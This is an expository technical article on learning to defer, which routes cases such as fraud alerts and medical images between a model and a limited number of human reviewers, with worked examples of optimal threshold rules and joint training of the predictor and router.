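# Routing cases between a model and a limited number of human experts: optimal allocation and differentiable training

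## The routing problem and what limits human review

Many organisations let a machine-learning model make some routine decisions and leave the rest to people. Banks do this with fraud alerts, hospitals with medical scans, and online platforms with posts that may break their rules. In the field called learning to defer, researchers study how to divide cases between a model and people, and how to train a model that will decide only some of the cases.

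Human experts are usually in short supply. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites company figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. *Regression Under Human Assistance* (De, Okati and colleagues, 2019) notes that patients in most countries wait months for a specialist's diagnosis in some medical specialties.

The running example is a bank whose screening software raises 2,000 fraud alerts a day. Its ten analysts can each read 20 of them, so they decide 200 and a model has to decide the other 1,800.

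### Terms and the average loss

Each alert is a case, where x is what the bank has on file about it and y is the true answer, fraud or not. The analysts are the reviewers, and h is a reviewer's decision. The predictor is the model that decides the alerts no reviewer reads, and m(x) is its decision. The router is the rule π that sends each alert to a reviewer (π(x) = 1) or to the predictor (π(x) = 0). Papers also call the router a triage policy, a rejector or a gate.

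A loss ℓ assigns a number to each decision, in the simplest case 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Fraud teams often need a loss that treats the two kinds of error differently, because turning away an honest customer costs less than letting a fraud through. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) tested their method on bank account applications. In their central setting, the loss for a wrongful rejection was 0.057 times the loss for a missed fraud.

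Capacity, written b, is the largest share of cases that reviewers can take: 200 out of 2,000, or 0.1. Coverage is the share that the predictor keeps, 0.9 when the analysts are fully busy. For n cases the system's average loss is then

average loss = (1/n) × [ sum of ℓ(m(x), y) over kept cases + sum of ℓ(h, y) over deferred cases ].

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, write the same quantity as an expectation, E, over all the cases that might arrive, and add the limit as a constraint:

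minimise L(π, m) = E[ (1 − π(x)) · ℓ(m(x), y) + π(x) · ℓ(h, y) ], subject to E[π(x)] ≤ b.

Suppose the predictor alone would get 150 of the 2,000 alerts wrong, with 60 of those mistakes among the 200 alerts it handles worst. The analysts get one alert in ten wrong, whichever alerts they read. If the router sends them the 200 worst, the predictor makes 90 mistakes on the rest and the analysts make 20, so total errors fall from 150 to 110 and the average loss falls from 0.075 to 0.055. If the router instead picks 200 alerts at random, the predictor makes about 135 mistakes on the rest and the analysts still make 20, for a total of about 155, which is worse than no review.

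Routing should therefore depend on the gain from review, which is the predictor's expected loss on a case minus the reviewer's. This gain averages 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 on the 200 worst alerts, but 0.075 − 0.1 = −0.025 on a random alert. The bank therefore benefits from having analysts review the worst alerts, even though they are less accurate than the predictor overall.

Something close to this happens with real data. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied photographs of the back of the eye that doctors use to detect diabetic eye disease. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, and an algorithm had one of about 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of this improvement came from extra human review rather than good routing, because the calculation reassigned the doctors' time saved by automating some images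 so that more doctors judged each of the others.

Reviewers disagree with one another, so h in the formula is a random quantity. Okati and colleagues prove that replacing h with the average reviewer's answer biases the estimated loss when the loss is the squared error. Averaging first makes contested cases look easier for people than they are. For example, if an alert is truly fraud (y = 1) and half the analysts answer 1 while half answer 0, the average answer is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. But the analyst who gets the case has an expected squared error of 0.5.

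### Why a yes-or-no decision gives no useful gradient

Most modern models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in the model, called parameters. The gradient tells how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Gradient descent works only where the loss has a slope. Suppose the router computes a score for each alert and defers when the score passes 0.5. If a small change in the parameters moves an alert's score from 0.430 to 0.431, the alert stays with the predictor and the loss does not change. The loss jumps only when the score crosses 0.5, so its slope is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jump. Counting the predictor's errors creates the same problem, and Grosse gives this as the reason for not training directly on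 the error count (*Training a Classifier*, lecture notes).

Trying every possible split is impractical because there are more than 10^280 ways to choose 200 alerts from 2,000, and each split has its own best predictor. De and colleagues proved that jointly choosing the cases and fitting the model is NP-hard even for ridge regression, a simple linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem efficiently.

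One remedy is to have the router output a probability p of deferring, as Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) do in *Predict Responsibly*. The expected loss on a case is then (1 − p) · ℓ(m(x), y) + p · ℓ(h, y), and its slope with respect to p is ℓ(h, y) − ℓ(m(x), y). Gradient descent therefore raises p on alerts where the analyst does better and lowers it where the model does better. During training, they sampled a yes-or-no decision from p for each example and used a smooth approximation to pass the gradient through the sampling step. Once trained, their system defers whenever p exceeds one half.

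The more common remedy is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the error count. Minimizing a well-chosen surrogate gives the same decisions as minimizing the error count itself. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and models, describes this as the typical approach.

Neither remedy by itself limits how many cases go to human review. If the analysts would do better than the model on 900 of the day's alerts, a perfectly trained soft router sends them all 900.

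### What "200 a day" can mean

The loosest form of the limit, E[π(x)] ≤ b, caps only the long-run share of cases sent to people, for example at a tenth of alerts over many days. A router can satisfy it while sending 350 alerts on Monday and 50 on Tuesday. With several reviewers, the limit can apply to each one separately or to all of them together. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives each agent a separate long-run limit and contrasts this with a shared budget, under which all the work could go to one cheap and accurate agent as long as the total stayed within the budget.

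Reviewers can have enough capacity on average and still be unable to review any posts in time. Lykouris and Weng construct a case in which all posts arrive early and all reviewers come on duty late, after every post has run its course. Capacity measured over the whole period is sufficient, and the long-run calculation gives a loss of zero.

A stricter definition of capacity limits how many cases each reviewer can take in each shift. Alves and colleagues divide the cases into batches, one for each working period, and set every reviewer's limit for each batch. They point out that balancing a team's workload over a month is not the same as balancing it daily. In the example, the router may send each of the ten analysts up to 20 alerts today. If one analyst is ill, the team's capacity drops to 180, which nobody knew when the model was being trained. This definition also distorts the problem,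 because it does not allow for alerts that can safely wait until tomorrow.

The third reading is a queue. Alerts go into a line, analysts work through it, and the backlog follows simple arithmetic:

next backlog = max(0, current backlog + cases deferred − cases that reviewers can decide).

Here the limit appears as waiting time rather than a daily ceiling, and how much a delay matters depends on the work. Delay is especially serious in Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, because a transfer is final once it settles. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and if no analyst has reviewed it by then, the money goes through. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this system. Under one fixed routing rule, 52% of alerts expired unread. Scheduling the same total analyst hours to match when alerts arrive cut this to 2%. The exact percentages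 depend on a number of assumed parameters, but a limit stated only as a daily total would be the same for both rosters.

All three readings differ from the fee used in much of the literature, which charges the system a fixed cost c for each deferral, so that the router defers whenever the gain from review exceeds c. A fee does not limit the number of deferrals. With c = 0.15, the bank's router might send 60 alerts on a quiet day and 600 during a wave of fraud, and ten analysts cannot read 600. Alves and colleagues reject constant fees because the availability of reviewers can change drastically over time. Choosing c is also difficult in some applications, according to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021).

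A fee per review is accurate when the bank buys reviews from an outside firm that will take any number at a set price. For a stable stream of cases, some fee will generally produce the same routing as a given cap. That fee is the shadow price, the loss that one more unit of reviewer capacity would remove. A system can also have more than one kind of penalty. Punzi and colleagues cover decision rules with no queue, while *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) sets separate penalties for a wrong answer from the model, for each deferral, and for each period a case waits.

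### From the reject option to algorithmic triage

The formal study of models that may decline to answer begins with Chow, who in 1957 derived the best rule both for a fixed penalty for abstaining and for a cap on how often the model abstains, as *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recounts. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave a general relation between the error rate and the abstention rate. Most later work used the fixed penalty. If the penalty is c, the model answers only when it is at least 1 − c confident. A parallel line of work, selective classification, kept the cap on the abstention rate instead.

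Researchers call this family of methods the reject option. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) sort the designs by how the rejector connects to the predictor. The rejector may use only the case itself, use the predictor's output, or form a single model with the predictor. In the classical formulation, a rejected case incurs a penalty and is not considered further.

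Madras and colleagues coined the term "learning to defer". They replaced the constant penalty for passing on a case with the loss of whoever decides it next, and showed that the reject option is the special case in which that loss is the same every time. In their example, a model is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment. A reject option would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The researchers lacked usable records of real decisions, so they used partly simulated decision-makers in their experiments.

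The literature on algorithmic triage dates from 2019 and made the scarcity of human effort a central concern. Raghu and colleagues treated automation as a problem of allocating a fixed amount of human effort, where a hard case may receive more than an easy one, but they trained their predictor on all cases as though it would decide every one. De and colleagues trained the model on the assumption that a set number of cases would go to people, at first only for ridge regression. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) provided a surrogate loss for problems with more than two possible answers. Okati and colleagues provided a gradient-based method that incorporates the cap b.

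The labels for these lines of research do not reliably describe their content. Okati and colleagues describe learning to defer as work that gives deferral a constant penalty and includes no human expert, yet they list Madras and colleagues, whose loss function includes the human decision-maker, under that label.

### Where the limit belongs

Three views have come out of this history. The first, held by Okati and colleagues and De and colleagues, is that training should account for b, the limit on human review. If people will handle 200 of 2,000 alerts, fitting the predictor to those 200 is wasted effort, and a model trained with the limit in mind can do better on the other 1,800.

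Alves and colleagues take the second approach. They train the predictor on all cases, estimate how often each reviewer is right, and apply the limit on human review afterwards, when the day's roster is known. They object that a specialised predictor is by design weakest on the cases it is meant to hand over, which are the cases it has to decide when half the team is absent.

On the third view, routing is a process that unfolds over time, and the other two views wrongly treat it as a single calculation. Models by Lykouris and Weng and by Saketos and colleagues make each deferral depend on the current backlog, so an alert worth reviewing when the queue is short may not be worth adding when it is long. In these models, only reviewed cases reveal the true answer, so the queue also determines how quickly the system learns where the predictor fails.

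Which of the three views is right depends on facts that vary between workplaces, including how many errors specialisation prevents, whether that benefit survives a change in staffing, and how much harm a case does while it waits. All three views also rely on an estimate of the reviewer's loss, usually based on past decisions, but a router that sends analysts only the hardest 200 alerts of the day may change how well they read them.

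## The best allocation when reviewers are scarce

All three views on where the limit belongs start from the same result. Suppose the bank has already chosen its predictor and knows how often the predictor and the analysts get each kind of alert wrong. The bank should then send analysts the alerts in order of gain from review, largest first, until the analysts run out of time or reviewing the next alert would no longer help.

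### Six alerts and two free slots

As an example, the table shows six alerts, with the chance that the predictor would get each one wrong and the chance that a reviewer would.

| Alert | Predictor's error | Reviewer's error | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| F | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

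Each column of errors adds up to an expected number of mistakes, which is 1.32 if the predictor handles every case and 0.75 if reviewers do. Reviewers are better on A, B, C and D, and the predictor is better on E and F, so with unlimited reviewers the best split lowers the total to 0.64.

Now suppose reviewers have time for only two alerts. Reviewing A and B removes 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 errors and leaves 0.77, which is almost as good as having people decide all six and takes a third of the work.

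Other plausible ways of filling the two slots do much worse. A common shortcut is to send reviewers the alerts that the predictor is least sure of, here C and A. The predictor is close to chance on C, but so is the reviewer, so reviewing it achieves little. Sending the alerts that reviewers are best at, D and F, is worse still, because the predictor is good at those too.

| Alerts that reviewers decide | Expected errors |
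|---|---|
| None | 1.32 |
| D and F (reviewers most accurate) | 1.25 |
| Two at random, on average | 1.13 |
| C and A (predictor least certain) | 0.97 |
| A and B (largest gains) | 0.77 |
| All six | 0.75 |
| A, B and D | 0.69 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.64 |

A third slot would go to D and remove another 0.08 errors, and a fourth would go to C and remove 0.05. A fifth would not reduce errors, since reviewers are more likely than the predictor to get E and F wrong.

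The value of the next slot is called the shadow price, which is 0.08 when reviewers have two slots and is useful for staffing. If the last of the bank's 200 reviewed alerts has a gain of 0.12, every alert further down the list has a gain of 0.12 or less, so an eleventh analyst who reads 20 more will remove at most 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 errors a day.

### The threshold rule and its proof

Okati and colleagues prove the result for a whole stream of cases. Write G(x) for the gain from review on case x:

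G(x) = E[ℓ(m(x), y) | x] − E[ℓ(h, y) | x].

For any fixed predictor m and any cap b, the best router defers a case when G(x) > t and keeps it otherwise. The threshold t is the value of τ ≥ 0 that minimises

τ · b + E[max(G(x) − τ, 0)].

This formula looks odd at first, but it follows from a short argument. The average loss from the previous section can be written as

L(π, m) = E[ℓ(m(x), y)] − E[π(x) · G(x)].

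The first term is the loss if the predictor decided everything, and routing cannot change it. The second term is the loss that review removes, so the best router makes it as large as the cap allows. For any τ ≥ 0 and any router that respects the cap,

E[π · G] = E[π · (G − τ)] + τ · E[π] ≤ E[max(G − τ, 0)] + τ · b.

The right-hand side is an upper bound on what any router can achieve, and it depends on τ. A router that defers exactly the cases with a gain above τ makes E[π · (G − τ)] equal to E[max(G − τ, 0)]. If those cases also make up exactly the share b, then τ · E[π] equals τ · b, so the router reaches the bound and no other router can do better.

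Minimising the ceiling over τ finds this point. The ceiling's slope is b minus the share of cases that qualify for review, meaning those with a gain above τ. Raising τ therefore lowers the ceiling while that share exceeds b, and the ceiling stops falling once the share drops to b.

For the six alerts with two slots, the upper bound on total errors removed is 2τ plus the sum of every gain's excess over τ. It is 0.68 at τ = 0, falls to 0.55 at τ = 0.08, stays there until τ = 0.25 and then rises. Reviewing A and B removes exactly the minimum, 0.55, and any threshold from 0.08 to just under 0.25 selects those two alerts. Adding a slot would increase the total removed by 0.08, and losing one would reduce it by 0.25. In a large stream of varied cases these two numbers are nearly equal, and t is the shadow price.

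The threshold τ is never negative because b is a maximum, so reviewers may leave some of their capacity unused. Suppose they had five slots for the six alerts. If τ could be negative, the formula would put it between −0.10 and −0.01, and the router would send F to fill the fifth slot, raising expected errors from 0.64 to 0.65. Keeping τ at zero or above leaves the fifth slot empty. The proof also requires τ ≥ 0, since otherwise E[π] ≤ b would not imply τ · E[π] ≤ τ · b.

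A threshold cannot separate alerts with exactly the same gain. If 300 alerts are tied and reviewers have room for 100 of them, the router has to pick 100 at random.

The threshold depends on b and on the mix of cases, so a threshold that suits one level of staffing is wrong for another. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) simulates sepsis alerts when nurses can respond to only some of them. Matching the best threshold's results with a fixed one would take roughly 67% more nurse capacity.

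Capacity also affected which model was better in that simulation. A sepsis model from Epic, a hospital software company, had the higher AUC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones across all thresholds. But another model did better when capacity covered only 5% to 15% of patients, because performance then depends on how well a model ranks the patients near the top of its list.

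### Why the riskiest cases may not be worth reviewing

Alert C is risky, but a reviewer can do little about it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested how much this matters when people check answers written by language models. They built a set of 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. A reviewer could correct some errors, such as a changed number, from the evidence supplied, but under the benchmark's rules others, such as an overstated conclusion, could not be corrected.

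When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, a ranking by risk of error caught almost the same number of wrong answers as a ranking that also considered how repairable and how serious each error was likely to be. But the risk ranking caught about 43 wrong answers that a reviewer could correct, compared with about 102 for the other ranking. The risk ranking left 88.1% of wrong answers uncorrected, and the other left 71.6%.

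This difference may not be the same size with real reviewers, because the researchers chose which types of error were repairable and gave the better ranking a repairability score for each type. When they added large random errors to those scores, that ranking still performed better in 84.3% of trials.

A review can also be useless even when the reviewer knows something the model does not. Suppose the bank freezes an account only if the chance of fraud is above five in six. The model gives an alert a 10% chance of fraud, and an analyst who reads the file would raise that to 40%. The review adds a lot of information, but the account stays open either way.

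Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, measure the value of a review by how much it is expected to improve the decision. They paired a chest X-ray model with five radiologists on five conditions. For each of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, they compared how much information the radiologist added with how much the decisions improved.

When both kinds of error were weighted equally, the decision threshold was a probability of one half, and information and value were positively correlated in all 25 pairs, with an average correlation of 0.48. When false alarms counted five times as much as missed cases, the threshold rose to five in six. No review then had any estimated value in 18 of the pairs, and the correlation was slightly negative in the other seven. Among the tenth of images on which radiologist and model disagreed most, 97.4% of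 reviews would have added no value.

Ranking cases by expected improvement used scarce reviews better than ranking them by uncertainty when reviews could often change the decision. When reviews could rarely change it, ranking by expected improvement did no better than picking the cases whose probability was closest to the cut-off.

In this study, the system combined the radiologist's answer with the model's probability. It could therefore ignore an unhelpful answer, so asking would never make an ideal system perform worse. In Okati and colleagues' set-up, the reviewer's answer replaces the model's, which is why alerts E and F have negative gains.

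### When some reviews take longer

So far every review has used one slot. Suppose instead that A takes 12 minutes, B and C take 5 minutes each, D takes 2, and an analyst has 12 minutes left in the shift. If the analyst starts with the case that has the largest gain, reviewing A will use all 12 minutes and remove 0.30 errors.

Dividing each gain by the review time gives 0.050 errors removed per minute for B, 0.040 for D, 0.025 for A and 0.010 for C. The analyst reviews B and D first, which takes 7 minutes. A no longer fits, so the last 5 minutes go to C. These three reviews remove 0.38 errors.

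Ranking by gain per minute usually works well, but it can fail. With 17 minutes, the analyst would again review B, D and C, removing 0.38 errors and leaving 5 minutes, which is too little time for A. Reviewing A and B instead would have taken exactly 17 minutes and removed 0.55 errors. This is an example of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses whole items of different sizes to fit a limited space. Park and colleagues note that ranking by value per unit of size is only a rule of thumb for solving it.

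The shortfall is at most the gain on the first case that did not fit. That can be a big loss for one analyst at the end of a shift, but it is small compared with a team's total gain from 200 reviews in a day.

### Several reviewers

With more than one reviewer, the bank also has to decide who reads what. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth prove that the best rule is still simple. Every agent, whether a person or a model, has a shadow price λ, and each case x goes to the agent a with the largest

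μ_a(x) − λ_a,

where μ_a(x) is the agent's expected reward on that case, for instance its chance of being right.

The proof assigns each agent a penalty for using its capacity, much like τ in the single-reviewer case. With the penalties fixed, each case can be routed independently, so the best router picks the agent with the highest reward after subtracting the penalty. The penalties are set so that each agent receives its intended share of the work.

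For example, suppose a second reviewer joins the first, and each has time for one alert. Their chances of being right on A and B are as follows. On the other four alerts, the second reviewer is no better than the first.

| Alert | Predictor | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Reviewer 1 is more accurate than Reviewer 2 on both alerts and does best on B. If Reviewer 1 takes B and Reviewer 2 takes A, the expected number of right answers is 0.95 + 0.65 = 1.60. Swapping the alerts raises it to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. Reviewer 1 should therefore take A, because Reviewer 2 is much less accurate than Reviewer 1 on A but only slightly less accurate on B.

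Prices of 0.20 for Reviewer 1, 0.10 for Reviewer 2 and zero for the predictor lead to this assignment when each case goes to whoever has the highest score after subtracting the price. On A, the resulting scores are 0.70 for Reviewer 1, 0.55 for Reviewer 2 and 0.60 for the predictor, so Reviewer 1 gets A. On B, they are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.70, so Reviewer 2 gets B. The predictor keeps C, D, E and F.

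With one reviewer and one predictor, the rule reduces to the threshold. The reviewer gets the case when μ_reviewer(x) − μ_predictor(x) is greater than λ_reviewer − λ_predictor. If the reward is the chance of being right, the first difference is the gain from review. If the predictor has no capacity limit, λ_predictor is zero and the threshold is λ_reviewer.

Wu, Kher and Smyth calculate exactly how much extra capacity would help in a simulated example. Two agents are equally good overall, and each is better on half of the cases, but the first can take only 30% of them, so it has to give up some cases at which it is better. On cases at the boundary between the two agents' shares, the first agent would be right 74% of the time and the second 26%. Letting the first agent take one more case would therefore add 0.481 correct answers on average.

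If the reviewer is better than the model on every case, every gain is positive, so the rule always uses the reviewer's full capacity and sends the cases where the reviewer's lead is largest. As capacity grows, the results approach those of the reviewer working alone.

If the predictor is better than the reviewers on every case, the best allocation depends on whether the limit is a maximum or an exact share. Okati and colleagues set a maximum, so reviewers get no cases. Wu, Kher and Smyth set an exact share for each agent, as a hospital might if its policy is that people decide 10% of cases. Reviewers then get the 10% of cases where they are worse than the predictor by the smallest margin, and the threshold is negative.

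An organisation might accept that drawback for reasons the formula leaves out, and the researchers mention safety and staff satisfaction. They also describe an online version that adjusts the prices as cases arrive.

### Giving hard cases more than one review

Raghu and colleagues treat the amount of human effort on each case as something to choose. A case can receive k units of effort, where a unit might be one doctor's opinion or a few minutes of one doctor's time. Let g(x) be the algorithm's loss on case x and f(x, k) the loss when people spend k units on it. The task is to choose a set S for the algorithm, a set T for people and an effort k_x for each case in T, so as to

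minimise Σ over S of g(x) + Σ over T of f(x, k_x), subject to Σ over T of k_x ≤ B,

where B is the total effort available. Sending every case to the algorithm is one possible solution, and so is having people do everything, with second opinions on the harder cases.

If each extra unit of effort on a case helps less than the one before, the threshold idea still applies. Each unit goes to the case where it reduces loss the most, until the budget runs out. Majority votes do not meet this condition, because a second doctor cannot outvote the first but a second and third together can.

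*Queue & AI* (2026) models people checking drafts written by AI and treats review time as continuous. Because time spent on one draft delays other work, the best choice below a certain level of risk is no review. Above that level, the best review time rises with the logarithm of the risk. This logarithmic relationship results if each additional minute of review catches the same fraction of the remaining errors.

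Raghu and colleagues used a simpler approach, which gives every case in T the same amount of effort. Suppose the budget averages c units per case and people handle a share β of the cases. Each of those cases then gets c/β units. The researchers rank cases by

f(x, c/β) − g(x),

and give the highest-scoring ones to the algorithm. This is the gain from review with its sign reversed, so a high score means that people are expected to do worse.

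The researchers tried this on the eye photographs from the previous section. Doctors grade each photograph from 1 to 5 for diabetic eye disease, and a grade of 3 or more means the patient needs a specialist. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the grades and set its cut-off so it referred as many patients as the doctors did. They tested it on images that many doctors had graded separately and a group had then discussed, and they treated the group's verdict as correct.

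The researchers compared the doctors and the network on each image by putting their error rates on the same scale. The doctors' error rate was the share of individual grades that differed from the group's verdict. The network's probabilities were poorly calibrated, so the researchers repeatedly drew one doctor's grade per image, counted the referrals, set the network to refer the same number of patients, and recorded how often it was wrong on each image. The doctors had the lower error rate on only about 5% of the images.

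Even so, dividing the work was better than full automation, with an error rate of about 3.5% against 4%.

This improvement arises partly because the algorithm's errors are unevenly spread. It made no errors on roughly 40% of the images and far more than average on a small group, where doctors could do better.

The other source is the time that automation frees. Suppose a clinic has 900 images and enough doctors for 900 opinions. If the algorithm takes 600 images, the other 300 can get three opinions each. Suppose that on one of these 300, a single doctor has a 20% chance of being wrong and the algorithm has a 15% chance, so replacing the algorithm with one doctor would make an error more likely. If three doctors make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time, so sending the image to all three is better than using the algorithm. Doctors tend to be misled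 by the same difficult images, so a real vote would help less.

Because of the second source, the 3.5% figure probably overstates how much triage would help a clinic that gives each image to one doctor. Okati and colleagues' rule covers that simpler situation, where each case gets one review or none.

The results depend greatly on how well the system ranks the images. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks, one to predict when the algorithm would be wrong and one to predict when doctors would disagree with each other. Ranking by the difference between the two predictions worked better than either full automation or doctors alone. Ranking by the true error rates, which no working system would know, worked much better still.

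Using only the algorithm's uncertainty also improved on both extremes, but by less. Part of the remaining gap may come from using disagreement between doctors as a proxy for their errors, because disagreement misses any image on which the doctors agree but are wrong.

The researchers also considered what happens if society regards a machine's mistake as far worse than a person's. They multiplied the algorithm's losses by λ, here a weight on errors. Even a very large λ does not rule out automation, because a loss of zero stays zero when multiplied. Ranking by uncertainty picked out 35% of the images on which the algorithm made no errors, and ranking with the two error predictors picked out 44%.

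Those error-free groups may not stay error-free on new cases. On a second set of images with noisier labels, Raghu and colleagues again found that triage was better than either extreme, and doctors did better than the algorithm on about 10% of the images. But in one of three training runs, the error predictors put two images that the algorithm got wrong near the front of the list. Those two images alone cut the average size of the error-free group from 24% of the images to 10%. A finite test with no errors shows only that errors are rare in a group, and even rare errors matter when λ is large enough.

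### What the rule assumes

The proof treats the gain on each case as known. But when an alert arrives, nobody knows the true answer or what the analyst would decide, so the router has to estimate the model's and the analyst's error rates from the file. Small mistakes in these estimates often do no harm, because only the order of cases near the threshold matters. Confusing C with D when filling a third slot adds 0.03 expected errors, while sending E in place of B adds 0.35.

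Choosing the cases with the highest estimated gains from review also favours those whose gains the router has overestimated, so review will usually remove fewer errors than estimated. Poor calibration can be especially damaging. In one simulation, Shah and colleagues shifted the model's probabilities moderately, and their score then gave a positive value to about half of the cases in which review had no value.

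The rule also assumes that a reviewer's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on the other cases the router sends them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead lets accuracy vary with the number of cases the reviewer has already handled.

Finally, the rule adds up losses case by case, which is wrong when cases are connected. Suppose ten alerts come from the same fraud ring, and each has a gain of 0.30 when considered alone. The rule sends all ten to analysts. But an analyst who recognises the ring from the first alert has settled the other nine too, so those nine slots could have gone to alerts that nobody will now read.

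## Training the predictor for the cases it will keep

The threshold rule in the previous section takes the predictor as fixed, but the bank also decides how to train it. Because experts will decide 200 of the day's 2,000 alerts, the predictor doesn't have to be accurate on those. Okati and colleagues argue for joint training for this reason. The best predictor depends on how the cases are divided, and vice versa, so they look for a predictor and a router that suit each other.

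Gomez Rodriguez's lecture *Learning under algorithmic triage* explains the idea with a straight line that predicts how severe a patient's disease is. When the true pattern is not straight, a line fitted to all the patients cannot fit them all well. If doctors see some of the patients, a line fitted only to the rest can follow them more closely.

### A predictor with only one answer

Suppose the bank wants to estimate how much money, in thousands, is at risk in each of four alerts. Its predictor gives the same figure for every alert, and the loss is the squared error. Analysts have time to read only one alert, and their squared error is 1 whichever one they read.

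| Alert | True amount | Loss if the predictor answers 4 | Loss if the predictor answers 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 10 | 36 | 64 |

Training on all four alerts gives an answer of 4, the average, and a total loss of 50. The gain from review is largest on S, so the router sends S to an analyst, and the total falls to 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 15.

The answer of 4 was a compromise between S and the other cases. If the bank retrains the predictor on P, Q and R alone, its answer becomes 2 and the total falls to 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3. The predictor's loss on S rises from 36 to 64, but this does no harm as long as an analyst reads S.

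### When an ordinary predictor falls short

The slope of the squared error (m − y)² in m is 2(m − y). When the answer m is 4, the slopes are 6, 4 and 2 on P, Q and R, and −12 on S. These add up to zero, so 4 is the best single answer for all four alerts. Once an analyst takes S, the slopes on the other three add up to 12, so lowering the answer reduces the loss.

Proposition 4 in the paper by Okati and colleagues extends this to any model with adjustable parameters. The best predictor for all cases has a best router, which defers some of those cases. If the predictor's average gradient over the deferred cases is not zero, then some other predictor, paired with its own best router, has a lower loss.

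The proof follows the same steps as the arithmetic. At the best predictor for all cases, the gradients over the kept and deferred cases sum to zero. If the gradient over the deferred cases is nonzero, the gradient over the kept cases is too, so some small change in the parameters lowers the loss on the kept cases. The router can stay fixed during this change, and updating it afterwards can only lower the loss further.

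Joint training doesn't help when the ordinary predictor's errors on the deferred cases cancel. If the average over all alerts is 4 and the analysts take two alerts worth 0 and 8, the slopes on those two are 8 and −8, which cancel, so the best answer for the rest is still 4. In a talk on the paper, Okati and colleagues state the condition more loosely, saying that joint training helps whenever the ordinary predictor cannot predict the deferred cases perfectly, which is slightly too broad.

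A very flexible predictor with enough data also gains little from joint training, because it can learn the best answer for each kind of case separately. Removing S from the training data would then not change its answer on P. Joint training therefore helps most when the predictor is too simple, or has too little data, to do well on all cases.

Proposition 5 applies to any predictor, however the bank trained it. If the predictor's average gradient over the cases it keeps is not zero, a better predictor exists. This suggests training the predictor by repeatedly following the gradient on the kept cases and then updating which cases it keeps.

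### The training procedure

The procedure needs past cases with a true answer y and at least one reviewer's recorded answer h. It then works as follows.

1. Take a small batch of training cases. For each one, compute the current predictor's loss minus the reviewer's loss, averaging over reviewers if several answered.
2. Rank the batch by this difference and set aside the top share b. Never set aside a case on which the predictor's loss is lower than the reviewer's, even if that leaves part of the share unused.
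3. Take a gradient step using only the remaining cases.
4. Move to the next batch, and go through the data several times.
5. When the predictor is finished, mark every training case as kept or deferred, and train a second model to reproduce those marks from x alone. This second model is the router.

Step 2 keeps the first max((1 − b)B, p) cases of a batch of B, where p is the number of cases on which the predictor does better. With b = 0.1 and a batch of 20 alerts, it keeps at least 18. If the analysts do better on only one of the 20, p is 19 and it keeps 19.

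Step 3 changes the parameters θ by

θ ← θ − (α/B) × [ sum of ∇ℓ(m(x), y) over kept cases ],

where α is the size of the step and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ. The reviewers' losses do not appear because their answers do not depend on θ. They affect training only through the ranking. The procedure never has to calculate the threshold t either, since taking the top share has the same effect.

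Step 5 is necessary because the ranking uses y and h, which the bank does not have for a new alert. The router therefore has to predict from the file whether the ranking would have sent the alert to a person. It gives each case a score, and cases above a cut-off go to people. Okati and colleagues choose the cut-off by cross-validation, testing several values on data held back from training.

Beyond ordinary training, the procedure only has to sort each batch and train the router once at the end. It can therefore handle the large neural networks and datasets used in deep learning.

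The quota applies within each batch rather than across the whole training set, so the procedure sets aside a somewhat different group of cases from the one the theory describes. Suppose the bank trains on 2,000 alerts in random batches of 20 and sets aside two from each. The 200 alerts with the largest gains will be spread unevenly, with none in about 12% of batches and three or more in about 32%. Roughly a quarter of the alerts set aside will therefore be outside the top 200, and the same number from the top 200 will stay in training. With batches of 200, the mismatch falls to about 8%.

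### What the theory guarantees

Proposition 6 says that the loss falls in every round of training. A round has two parts. First, the predictor improves on the cases that the old router left it. Then the router changes to suit the new predictor. If m₁ and π₁ are the old predictor and its best router, and m₂ and π₂ are the new ones, then

L(π₂, m₂) ≤ L(π₁, m₂) < L(π₁, m₁).

The first inequality holds because π₂ is by definition the best router for m₂. The second holds because gradient descent with small enough steps lowers a smooth loss, unless the gradient is already zero.

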